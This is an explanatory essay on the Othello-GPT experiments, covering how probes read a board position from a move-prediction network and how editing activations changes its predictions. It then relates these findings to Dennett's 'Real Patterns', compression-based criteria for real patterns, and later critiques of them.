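# Real patterns and the status of world models found inside neural networks

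## How a board position is read out of a network that has seen only moves

In neural network research, a world model is an internal state of a network that mirrors the state of whatever the network's data are about, and that the network uses to produce its output. Since 2022, researchers have found states that seem to fit this description inside networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. They can work out the position on a game board or a location on a map from the numbers inside such a network, and they can change its predictions by changing those numbers. There is dispute over how to describe these findings. One view is that the network represents the board, whether or not anyone looks. Another is that "representation" is researchers' shorthand for something more mundane. In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that bears on this dispute. Under his test,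 a pattern is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data in full.

Most of the discussion starts from one experiment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board position inside it.

### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. Suppose black opens at E3. The white disc on E4 now lies between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White replies at D3, which turns the black disc on D4 white.

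The written record of this game is "E3, D3". It doesn't include E4 or D4, though the discs on both have changed colour, or show who made which move. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast this with chess, where the move list shows fairly directly that a black knight stands on D4. In Othello, a disc that black placed three moves ago may well be white by now, so anyone who wants to know the board position has to replay the flips.

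Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, predicts the next move in a game of Othello. It takes the list of moves so far and outputs, for each square, the probability that the next move falls there. It is built like a language model, with moves in place of words. Its vocabulary has 60 items, one for every square except the four central ones, which hold discs from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that these items are squares, that C4 is next to B4, or that the game is a contest between two sides.

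The network turns each move into a list of 512 numbers and passes that list through eight layers, or rounds of arithmetic. Each layer first brings in information from the lists for earlier moves, a step called attention, and then recombines the numbers. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that start out random. During training, a program compares each prediction with the move that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that move more probable. The weights stay fixed after training. The 512 numbers that a layer produces for a move are called the activations at that layer and position. A partial game of 30 moves produces a grid of 8 by 30 such lists, and any board the network represents has to be somewhere in that grid.

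Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, made of random legal moves, and another on championship games drawn from about 140,000 matches between human players. They then checked, at every step of games held back from training, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since run the released network on 1,000 new random games and got a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. The rate fell to 98.67% just after a pass, when a player with no legal move skips a turn, which the game record doesn't mark.

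Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have stored them all, and Li and colleagues also tested directly whether it relied on memorised games. Black has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that begins with one of them, C5, which amounts to a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on 20 million games from the other three quarters still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some boards from the withheld games also occur in the training games, reached by a different order of moves. But the network's input consists only of moves, so memorised sequences would not have helped. The result does not rule out that the network relies on many loose correlations between moves and has nothing inside it that corresponds to a board.

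### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. Li and colleagues fed partial games to the network, recorded the activations at the last move, and paired them with the true board, which an ordinary Othello program can compute from the moves. They then trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the 512 activation values alone. They used 80% of the pairs for training and tested the probes on the rest.

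They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. Its formula is $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the list of activations, $W$ holds the probe's weights, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, adds an intermediate step in which ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This lets it respond to combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can pick out.

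The error rates below, in percent of squares, run from the best of the eight layers to the worst.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Synthetic games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so some information about the board can be recovered even from the network with random weights. Random weights still preserve some information about which moves were played, and the moves alone are enough to predict most of the board. Garg found that a decoder could get about 80% of squares right from a record of which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, without computing any flips. An accuracy of 74% on an untrained network therefore shows very little, and the informative comparison is between the trained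 and untrained networks under the same kind of probe. Training makes a modest difference with a linear probe, but with a nonlinear one it reduces the error from about 26% to 1.7%. This gap is too large to be noise, since Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random seeds and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points.

The representation of the board seems to form gradually across the layers. In the synthetic network, the nonlinear probes' error falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the eighth, perhaps because the last layer's activations are mainly used to choose a move. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had been in their current state for a while, and worse on squares that had just changed or had not changed for a long time. The weights of each square's probe can be treated as a direction in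 the space of activations. When Li and colleagues plotted these directions in three dimensions, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in something like a bent grid. The untrained network yielded a more jumbled version of the same grid, which is a reason not to read too much into the plot.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she was unimpressed by the nonlinear result at first, because a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the board from a compressed copy of the move list. She reconsidered after *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that linear probes suffice when the squares are coded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

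### Changing one square

A successful probe shows that someone can recover the board from the activations, but not that the network uses that information to make its predictions. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations while the network was running and checked whether the predictions changed as the altered board required.

In one of their examples the square E6 holds a white disc, and they wanted the network to go on as if the disc were black. The procedure was roughly this:

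1. Run the network on the moves so far, up to a chosen starting layer, and take the 512 activations at the last move.
2. Read the board from them with the probes. Call this board *B*; it has white on E6.
3. Write down a target board *B′*, identical to *B* except for a black disc on E6.
4. Adjust the 512 numbers in small steps until the probes read *B′*.
5. Put the adjusted numbers back, compute the next layer, and make the same adjustment there, and so on up to the eighth layer.
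6. Compare the moves that the network now predicts with the moves that are legal on *B′*.

The adjustment in step 4 is ordinary gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probes' reading of the activations $x$, $L$ measures the distance from that reading to the target board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The intervention uses the same calculus as training a probe, but it adjusts the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed, instead of the reverse.

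Step 5 is needed because a single edit does not last. The activations at earlier moves still encode the old board, and the next layer draws on them through attention. Li and colleagues traced one case layer by layer. They flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but after the sixth the probes again showed the original colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour held. The starting layer also matters. Starting too early disturbs layers in which the board has not yet formed, while starting too late leaves the network too little computation to turn the new board into new moves. Starting at the fourth layer, which meant editing five layers in all, worked best.

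They measured the effect on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If *B′* allowed eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without it, the averages against *B′* were 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every seventeen positions, compared with more than one per position without the edit.

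The unreachable boards are the more informative half of the test. They include positions with two separate blocks of discs, which no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network could not have learned from any game which moves tend to follow such positions, but its predictions still followed the rules as applied to the edited board.

The same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares, so editing one square could disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for disturbing the rest of the board, but it made no clear improvement. The error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's strength.

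They also used the method to find which squares a given prediction depended on. They flipped each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal: those holding the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect, since it had learned from people who were trying to win.

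Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, call the Othello-GPT experiment the canonical evidence for world models in sequence predictors. They point to replications with other architectures and to similar findings in chess networks and in language models' handling of places and dates. They also trained networks on mixtures of two games that share a board but differ in their rules; in one variant, trapped discs leave the board instead of flipping. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's internal board for the other nearly as well as that game's own probes. Still, Beckmann and Queloz fairly liken Othello-GPT to a fruit fly. Othello has only 64 squares, with three states each and no hidden information, and success there does not guarantee that a network could track anything as open-ended and noisy as the world that people write about.

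### Does the network represent the board?

Kenneth Li retold the experiment as a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After a while it starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control, and doesn't comment on whether it understands what it hears.

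Unlike the seeds in the parable, which anyone can see, a board in 512 numbers can't be seen until someone trains a probe, with the true boards as the answers. Beckmann and Queloz give the sceptic an analogy. A climate simulation may contain no variable for the jet stream, yet a suitable classifier could recover the jet stream from the simulation's state. Few people would say that the simulation therefore understands jet streams. The interventions make Othello-GPT harder to dismiss, since researchers can also use the recovered board to control the output.

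Part of the disagreement is over the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels: a state may carry information about something, carry information that the system could use, or carry information that the system does use. The nonlinear probes establish that the network's state carries information about the board, and the interventions are evidence that the network uses it. But Baker and colleagues also note that carrying information gives no basis for calling a state mistaken, and for many philosophers the possibility of being mistaken is what separates a representation from a mere correlate. A state that can be correct or incorrect has content, which is what the state represents as being the case.

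Realists, instrumentalists and enactivists disagree about whether the network's internal states have content. Realism about representation is the view that some internal states represent, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. A realist can say that after the edit Othello-GPT represents E6 as black and is wrong about the game. Instrumentalism is the view that representational descriptions are tools for prediction and need not be literally true of the system. For an instrumentalist, "the network takes E6 to be black" is worth saying because it helps us predict the network's moves. Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, defend radical enactivism, the view that basic cognition is skilled interaction without content. They accept that organisms are sensitive to covariation (reliable correlation between one thing and another) but deny that this amounts to content. An enactivist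 who extended the view to networks could accept all the experiment's results and still hold that nothing in Othello-GPT is right or wrong about E6.

The choice between realism and instrumentalism may be a false one. Dennett opened *Real Patterns* (1991) by complaining that philosophers tend to allow only two answers to whether beliefs exist, yes and no, and looked for a position in between. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, doubts that there is room for one. Ramsey examines three attempts to keep talk of representation while taking it less than literally, and argues that each one misdescribes what scientists do, turns out to be plain realism, or turns out to be the view that there are no representations.

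## Dennett's middle position: a pattern is real if it compresses the data

Dennett developed his middle position while writing about human beliefs rather than machines. People predict one another by working out what others believe and want, which philosophers call folk psychology, and they are mostly right. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain this success without assuming that anyone will ever find beliefs as separate items in the brain. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a physical part, but it helps us work out when the chair will tip over.

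Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity drew opposite objections. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied with the example of the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, and it exists if abstract objects exist at all, but no science has a use for it. Dennett said that good abstract objects differ from the lost-sock centre because they belong to a description of a real pattern.

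### Three stances

Dennett had earlier distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. The physical stance involves working from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance is a shortcut that involves assuming the system has a job and does it properly. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it for seven, without needing to know whether it contains springs or a chip. The intentional stance is a bolder shortcut that involves treating the system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires such an agent would have in its position, and predicting that it will act sensibly given those beliefs and desires. People who play chess against a computer do this when they expect it to protect its queen.

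Each shortcut trades some reliability for ease. When the stances disagree, the physical prediction is more reliable than the design prediction, which is more reliable than the intentional one. For example, a clock with a broken spring won't ring, even if it was designed to. But the physical stance is often too laborious to use. We can easily predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick, but it would be hopeless to try to do so by tracing the light from brick to eye and the signals from eye to muscle. A prediction can also be useful without being exact. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of a chess player's legal moves, but that still leaves very few to consider.

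In 1987 Dennett wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective". Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, quotes this remark and explains that it did not satisfy critics because they wanted objectivity to mean more than successful prediction. Jerry Fodor joked that with instrumentalism "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". In *Real Patterns* Dennett tried to identify what features of the world the stance is right about.

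### Six frames of dots

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six. In each row it printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which form five black bars, and random noise altered some of the dots. The noise ranges from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the worst. The bars are still visible at 25% but gone at 50%, where readers know only from Dennett that the same program produced the frame.

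Dennett denies that the bars are also in the worst frame. He holds that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, so an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. To make "discernible" precise, he borrows a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Suppose you have to send a frame to someone who must reproduce it exactly. You can always send it dot by dot, at one bit each, in a 900-bit message called the bit map. If a shorter message would do, the series of dots has a pattern; otherwise it is random. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

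For a fairly clean frame, the shorter message states the rule for the bars and then lists the dots that break it. Dennett gives no totals, but information theory supplies them. If $p$ is the share of dots that break the rule, and stating the rule takes $R$ bits, the cost is about

$$R + 900 \times H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$, the binary entropy, is the average number of bits per dot that the best possible code needs to record which dots break the rule. It is 0 when no dots break it and 1 when a random half of them do.

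| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The last column shows how long the rule can be before the message is no shorter than the bit map. A few small numbers specify the bars (ten rows, ninety dots, runs of ten), so a compact code can state the rule in a few dozen bits. That is a tiny share of the available length at 1% noise and a large share at 33%. At 50%, no rule can shorten the message, because the exceptions alone take as many bits as the bit map.

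The length of the message depends heavily on the code used to list the exceptions. The obvious code gives each dot's number, which takes ten bits, since 900 lies between $2^9$ and $2^{10}$. Nine exceptions then take 90 bits, not far from the ideal 73. But 90 exceptions take 900 bits, so at 10% noise the message is already no shorter than the bit map, even though anyone can still see the bars. The failure of one inefficient description to compress the data is therefore no evidence that the data have no pattern.

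The amount of data matters too. At 45% noise, the bar rule saves about 6.5 bits per frame, which is fewer than it takes to state the rule. Over a hundred such frames, it saves about 650 bits, more than enough to state the rule, so the bars count as real. Dennett can accept this because he treats a frame as part of a larger body of data, but it means that a finding of "no pattern" applies only to the data examined.

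Naming the frames A to F and sending only the letter "F" would shorten the message, but only by moving the information into a codebook, which the receiver would need to turn the letter back into 900 dots. A general system would need a name for each of the $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a typical name would be about 900 bits long. The same problem may arise whenever the decoder holds a lot of information of its own, and Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter criterion to address it.

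A further difficulty is that there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a set of data. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore replaces it with total description length, the bits needed for a model plus the bits needed for the data given that model. People can calculate or estimate this total once they have chosen a class of models and a code. In Gładziejewski's example the data are the 16 digits 0110111001101110. The model "Repeat 01" takes only 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, so its total is 12 bits if we simplify by counting one bit per error. "Repeat 01101111" takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10, while copying out the whole string takes 16. The second model therefore has the shortest total of the three. But the string is an exact repetition of 01101110, and a model that uses this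 block, which Gładziejewski doesn't list, needs only 8 bits. The example thus also illustrates Dennett's clause about descriptions that nobody has concocted, because there may be a better model than any of those listed.

Gładziejewski uses this measure to connect Dennett with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors in its predictions. On this reading, people come to divide the world into everyday objects by compressing their sensory input. This is useful for Dennett's criterion because it separates the mathematical question of whether, and by how much, a description compresses the data from the practical question of which compression is best to use. The answer to the practical question depends on how much detail the user needs and how much computing power they have.

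Gładziejewski also remarks that a language model is a compressed version of its training text. The dispute about representation concerns a different compression, so Othello-GPT does not pass Dennett's test just by compressing Othello games. The data here are facts about the network, and Othello-GPT passes if describing it in terms of a board is shorter than listing those facts.

### Jones, Brown and the price of accuracy

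People do not always want an exact copy. Sometimes they only need to know that a frame shows bars with 25% noise, so they treat two frames with the same amount of noise in different places as the same. Sometimes they ignore the noise altogether. Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data without disagreeing about any dot.

Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown both bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees a pattern of bars with, say, 33% noise. He allows for that error rate when choosing odds, and he makes money. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, using a much more complicated rule that leaves only 5% of the dots unexplained. Brown tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would have gone broke betting on an illusion, and that his simpler rule lets him place more bets than Brown.

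The formula for the frames gives 823 bits for Jones's exceptions over 900 dots and only 258 for Brown's. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall as long as its rule is less than 565 bits longer than Jones's. In Dennett's view, both patterns are real whichever description is shorter, because both do better than chance. Which one to use depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort calculation takes. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

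### A chess computer in the Game of Life

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. The game is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows this rule and the present state of the grid can calculate every later state, so the physical stance never fails here.

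Some arrangements allow much quicker predictions. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears in its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, without applying the rule once. The prediction holds only if nothing gets in the way. An eater, for example, is an arrangement that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its own shape. Gliders and movement are not part of the rule. No cell moves, and before long a glider consists of entirely different cells. Talking about gliders and eaters means taking the design stance, which saves a lot of work at a small risk of error.

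Conway's grid can also hold a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, built from gliders and eaters. William Poundstone calculated that a version able to copy itself would take up about $10^{13}$ cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett supposes that such a machine is playing chess against itself. Predicting the next move from the cells would mean following a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand ticks. But someone who suspects that the machine is playing chess, and works out which streams of gliders stand for which moves, can look for White's best move instead. This prediction may fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes far less computation than following the cells.

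Dennett compares the observer to a codebreaker who tries interpretations until one works. Researchers who train probes on Othello-GPT are in much the same position, except that they have the right answers from the start, so more of the success may be due to the probe.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman warns against taking the Game of Life as a model of science, because it has an exact bottom level that determines everything else and its gliders appear in only one kind of data. The objects of science generally show up in several independent ways. For example, the last doubters accepted atoms when different methods of counting them gave the same number. Scientific descriptions also lose information. We can learn a good deal about a gas from its temperature and pressure, but we can't recover the position of each molecule from them. By Ladyman's standard, a decoded board that shows up both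 in a probe's readings and in the effects of an intervention has a stronger claim to be real than one that only a probe can find.

### Two interpreters of Ella

Jones and Brown return as interpreters of a woman called Ella. Each has a theory of what she believes and wants. The theories agree in outline but differ in places, and both predict her behavior well. Sometimes both men are right or both are wrong, but when they disagree, each wins some of the time, and neither can learn anything from these wins that would improve his theory. Then Brown's theory implies that Ella will kill herself, while Jones's implies that she won't.

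Even if she does, Dennett thinks it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones can attribute the failure to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett agrees that there must have been evidence in Ella's brain, at least in the last few seconds, but says that using it means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Both interpreters had accepted from the start that they would ignore such details and sometimes be wrong as a result.

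Dennett claims that two theories of Ella's beliefs could both be compact and reliable over the long run, yet disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which of them describes her real beliefs. This is his version of W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation, the thesis that two translation manuals can fit all the evidence and still differ. Dennett still holds that some interpretations are better than others. A theory is wrong if it can survive only with absurd excuses, such as that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil.

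Dennett's argument establishes less than the story suggests. He stipulates that nothing in the record favours either theory, and he admits that in many real cases one would eventually prove better. He needs only the possibility that in some cases neither would. Whether two descriptions of the same neural network could be equally well supported is a separate and more practical question, since researchers can examine a network far more closely than Ella's friends can examine Ella.

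### Five explanations of the same success

Dennett compares his view with those of four other philosophers. He thinks all five accept that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour well, but they disagree about why.

| Philosopher | Why talk of beliefs predicts well | Are beliefs real? |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | The brain contains sentences in a language of thought, which produce behaviour through some noise | Yes, as things in the head |
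| Donald Davidson | Such talk measures complicated dispositions, and rival interpretations differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do | Yes |
| Dennett | Such talk measures dispositions, but rival interpretations can make different predictions | Yes, as patterns |
| Richard Rorty | The pattern is in the eye of the people who use such talk | Only in that sense |
| Paul Churchland | Such talk roughly tracks processes that neuroscience will describe much better | No |

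In Fodor's explanation, as in the program that printed the bars, noise partly hides a clean underlying process. Dennett made a second set of frames to show that a similar result can arise in other ways. He began with dots clustered around five centres, with no edges anywhere, and applied a simple contrast enhancer. It repeatedly picked a strip three dots high and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Sharp-edged bars appeared, though nobody had put them in. A careful observer can tell these frames from the first set because the edges are sometimes a dot out of place, but "five bars" may still be the most sensible description of both.

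Dennett and Churchland suspect that language acts on beliefs like the contrast enhancer, because words are discrete and make a report of what someone thinks more sharply defined than whatever is going on in the brain. If they are right, success with the intentional stance is evidence neither for nor against sentences in the head. Dennett says only that Fodor has claimed more than the evidence supports.

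Dennett answers Rorty by comparing folk psychology with astrology, which also offers its followers an elaborate system of patterns. People have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but no one has done so by betting on them. He concedes to Churchland that neuroscience will explain more of the noise than folk psychology can, as would any lower-level description, with a bit map of the brain as the limiting case. But people will give up talk of beliefs only for something that is more accurate and still practical to use, and Dennett offers to take bets on whether such a replacement will arrive.

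Some readers of a draft thought that this left beliefs without any influence on what people do. In a footnote, Dennett replies that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, a difference that makes a further difference, which one can test by changing one thing and watching another. For example, a sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what people can understand from the sign affects the size of the crowd more reliably than changing its colour or lettering, so the meaning is the right cause to cite. Li and colleagues run the same kind of test when they edit single discs in Othello-GPT's decoded board.

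Dennett ends by asking whether his view is instrumentalism or realism, and declines to choose because "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". According to Danny Reviews' *Dennett Philosophy*, however, Christopher Viger finds that the intentional stance mixes an instrumentalist position with a modestly realist one. Both are visible in the dot frames. Some description is more compact than the bit map regardless of what anyone thinks, but users choose among such descriptions. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, complains that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids saying how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. The complaint has some merit, since Dennett explains why the higher level is worth using but deliberately leaves open what sort of mechanism lies beneath it.

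### Haugeland on what makes recognition correct

Dennett has two definitions of a pattern. The mathematical one is that a pattern makes data compressible, and the other is that a pattern is something an observer could recognise. In the essay *Pattern and Being* (1993), John Haugeland asked what it takes to recognise a pattern correctly.

In *Reading for Feburary* (Streetlight, 2016), an online discussion of the essay, a reader gives an example that shows the difficulty. Suppose someone plans a chess game in advance and declares that each time the phone rings, the next move has taken place. The game would go the same way with any other repeated event, so this person has not discovered that the phone plays chess. Haugeland requires recognition to be answerable to the thing recognised, while the standards of correctness come "from above", from the larger pattern to which the thing belongs. To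 see a piece as a bishop is to see it as something that must move diagonally. If it moves straight ahead, something is wrong. The piece may have been a rook, the observer may have misjudged the move, or bishops may have other powers than the observer supposed, and no rule determines which to conclude.

Recognising a bishop therefore takes two kinds of skill, which Haugeland, according to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, calls mundane and constitutive. Mundane skills include telling the pieces apart and telling a diagonal move from a straight one. Constitutive skills let one tell whether what one has recognised accords with the rules. Haugeland holds that neither kind comes first. There are no bishops without the rules of chess, and no one could check whether a move follows the rules without recognising the pieces.

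Dennett has a good answer to the case of the phone. The planned game does not shorten a record of when the phone rang, and anyone who used it to bet on the next ring would do no better than chance. All of the chess is in the codebook. But this doesn't fully answer Haugeland's question. To settle a bet on the next chess move, someone has to recognise which move took place, and the bit map does not contain a standard for deciding this. Dennett accepts something similar for beliefs, since the intentional stance already assumes that the agent is broadly rational.

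In Othello-GPT's case, the standard is the rules of Othello, and the researchers apply it. They can tell when a decoded board is wrong by comparing it with the true board. Haugeland's essay gives a reason to ask whether anything in the network does something comparable, or whether all the correcting happens outside it.

### Whether usefulness amounts to existence

Champagne develops a more direct objection on Churchland's side. According to this objection, noise exists only for observers. Matter itself contains no exceptions or approximations, so a description that tolerates noise doesn't fully match what is there. The bit map takes longer to use but avoids this error. A shorter description helps creatures with limited time, but on this view its usefulness to them shouldn't persuade a materialist that anything exists beyond what the bit map lists.

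Champagne replies that the argument would rule out science along with folk psychology. We understand the solar system through Newton's laws, which compress records of the planets' positions by leaving out a great deal, not by storing every position. If tolerance for noise disqualifies beliefs, it also disqualifies orbits. This reply is strong against anyone who wants to eliminate only the mind and keep the rest of science, but weaker against someone willing to say that orbits are also only a convenience.

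McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, makes the opposite objection, that the criterion excludes nothing. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. For instance, heights of the sea surface are the sum of a smooth ellipsoid, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation, and a remainder in which they find the effects of gravity, tides and wind. McAllister asks why the patterns scientists pick out should be more real than the rest. Compression can't be the reason, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise. Suppose a cause produces one pattern, and the data also fit a second, bogus pattern less closely. Changing the other causes at work could alter the noise until the bogus pattern compressed the data better than the first. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

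Part of this argument assumes that a real pattern must give the best compression. Dennett requires only that it give a shorter description than the bit map, so several patterns can pass at once. But not every pattern passes. A pattern of 900 randomly chosen dots takes about 900 bits to state. It matches a frame in about half the places by chance, so correcting the mismatches takes about another 900 bits. The total is twice the length of the bit map, and almost all of the patterns that McAllister counts fail in this way.

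McAllister could answer that these are still facts about the length of messages, and that the length of a pattern's description doesn't show whether anything in the world corresponds to it. McAllister and Dennett have different aims here. McAllister wants a way to distinguish patterns that have their own cause from those that don't, and compression doesn't provide one. The bar rule describes Dennett's second set of frames well, for example, although no bar-printing process produced them. Compression does show that the data have an order someone could exploit, but a claim about the mechanism, in a brain or a network, needs further evidence.

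### Ladyman and Ross remove the observer

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists, in which to be is to be a real pattern. They kept the requirements of prediction and compression, but they didn't want a pattern's reality to depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. By their definition, a pattern must support calculations about cases nobody has yet observed, from a perspective that is physically possible, even if no one occupies it. They also hold that a pattern is real only if a full description of the world requires it.

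This last requirement proved hard to state. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez simplify the definition to say that a pattern is real if it carries information about some set of data and no shorter pattern is enough to reproduce all of those data. Their counterexample joins three random strings of 200 megabytes each and repeats the result, giving 1,200 megabytes of data that 600 megabytes are enough to reproduce. The first string counts as a real pattern, as it should. But if 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise are added to it, the padded string also counts as real, because it still carries information about the data and nothing under 600 megabytes can reproduce them in full. The same problem arises for almost any real pattern with irrelevant material added.

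Suñé and Martínez repair the definition by comparing patterns with one another. A pattern is dispensable if some simpler pattern contains all the information it contains about the data, and it is real if it is informative and not dispensable. The unpadded string makes the padded one dispensable. Neither Jones's bars nor Brown's finer pattern makes the other dispensable, because Jones's is simpler and Brown's adds information. The definition therefore still allows more than one real pattern, as Dennett does, without mentioning anyone's interests.

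McAllister reads Ladyman and Ross's definition as allowing at most one real pattern in any set of data, and calls that restriction arbitrary. The counterexample suggests instead that the definition, at least in its simplified version, is too permissive. McAllister's other objection is harder to answer. Ladyman and Ross appeal to what is physically possible, so they rely on current physics to decide which patterns are real, even though the patterns are supposed to be our evidence for physics. They would probably not consider this a defect, since they want metaphysics to start from established science.

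Which patterns are real still depends on scale, even if it doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. As the two explain in IAI's *Coding the Universe*, there are no tables at the scale of atoms. Ladyman cites Maxwell's definition of a particle as a body so small that the distances between its parts don't matter for the purpose in hand, which makes a planet a particle for some purposes. People choose the purpose, but that doesn't guarantee that the description will work. Classical mechanics won't predict the behaviour of electrons, whatever purpose they choose. Ladyman responds to the charge that usefulness is not existence by arguing that anyone who ignores a pattern of this kind misses something about the world. For Othello-GPT, this means that talk of a board must be more than convenient. There must be something about the network that we would fail to predict or explain if we left the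 board out.

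## The realist reading: the decoded board is a working part of the network

For a realist, the decoded board is a working part of the network, and a description that left it out would miss that part. The case for this is easiest to follow as an answer to Jerry Fodor. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls Fodor an "industrial strength" realist. Fodor thought that talk of beliefs picks out a pattern in what people do, dimly and with many exceptions, but that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in the structures of the brain, with less noise. Dennett imagines finding it with a "syntactoscope", which would pick out the sentences of Fodor's language of thought by their form alone.

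Nobody has such an instrument for brains, but probes do a somewhat similar job on networks. A realist can argue that probing Othello-GPT has revealed roughly what Fodor asked for.

### The same board from two sides

Even with only the lists of moves and the network's predictions, we could summarise nearly all the predictions in one short rule: the move to which the network gives the highest probability is legal on the board produced by replaying the game. By Dennett's test, that already makes the board a real pattern in the network's behaviour.

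A probe that uses only the network's activations recovers the same board that can be inferred from the network's predictions. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the network might have relied on loose correlations between moves, without representing the board.

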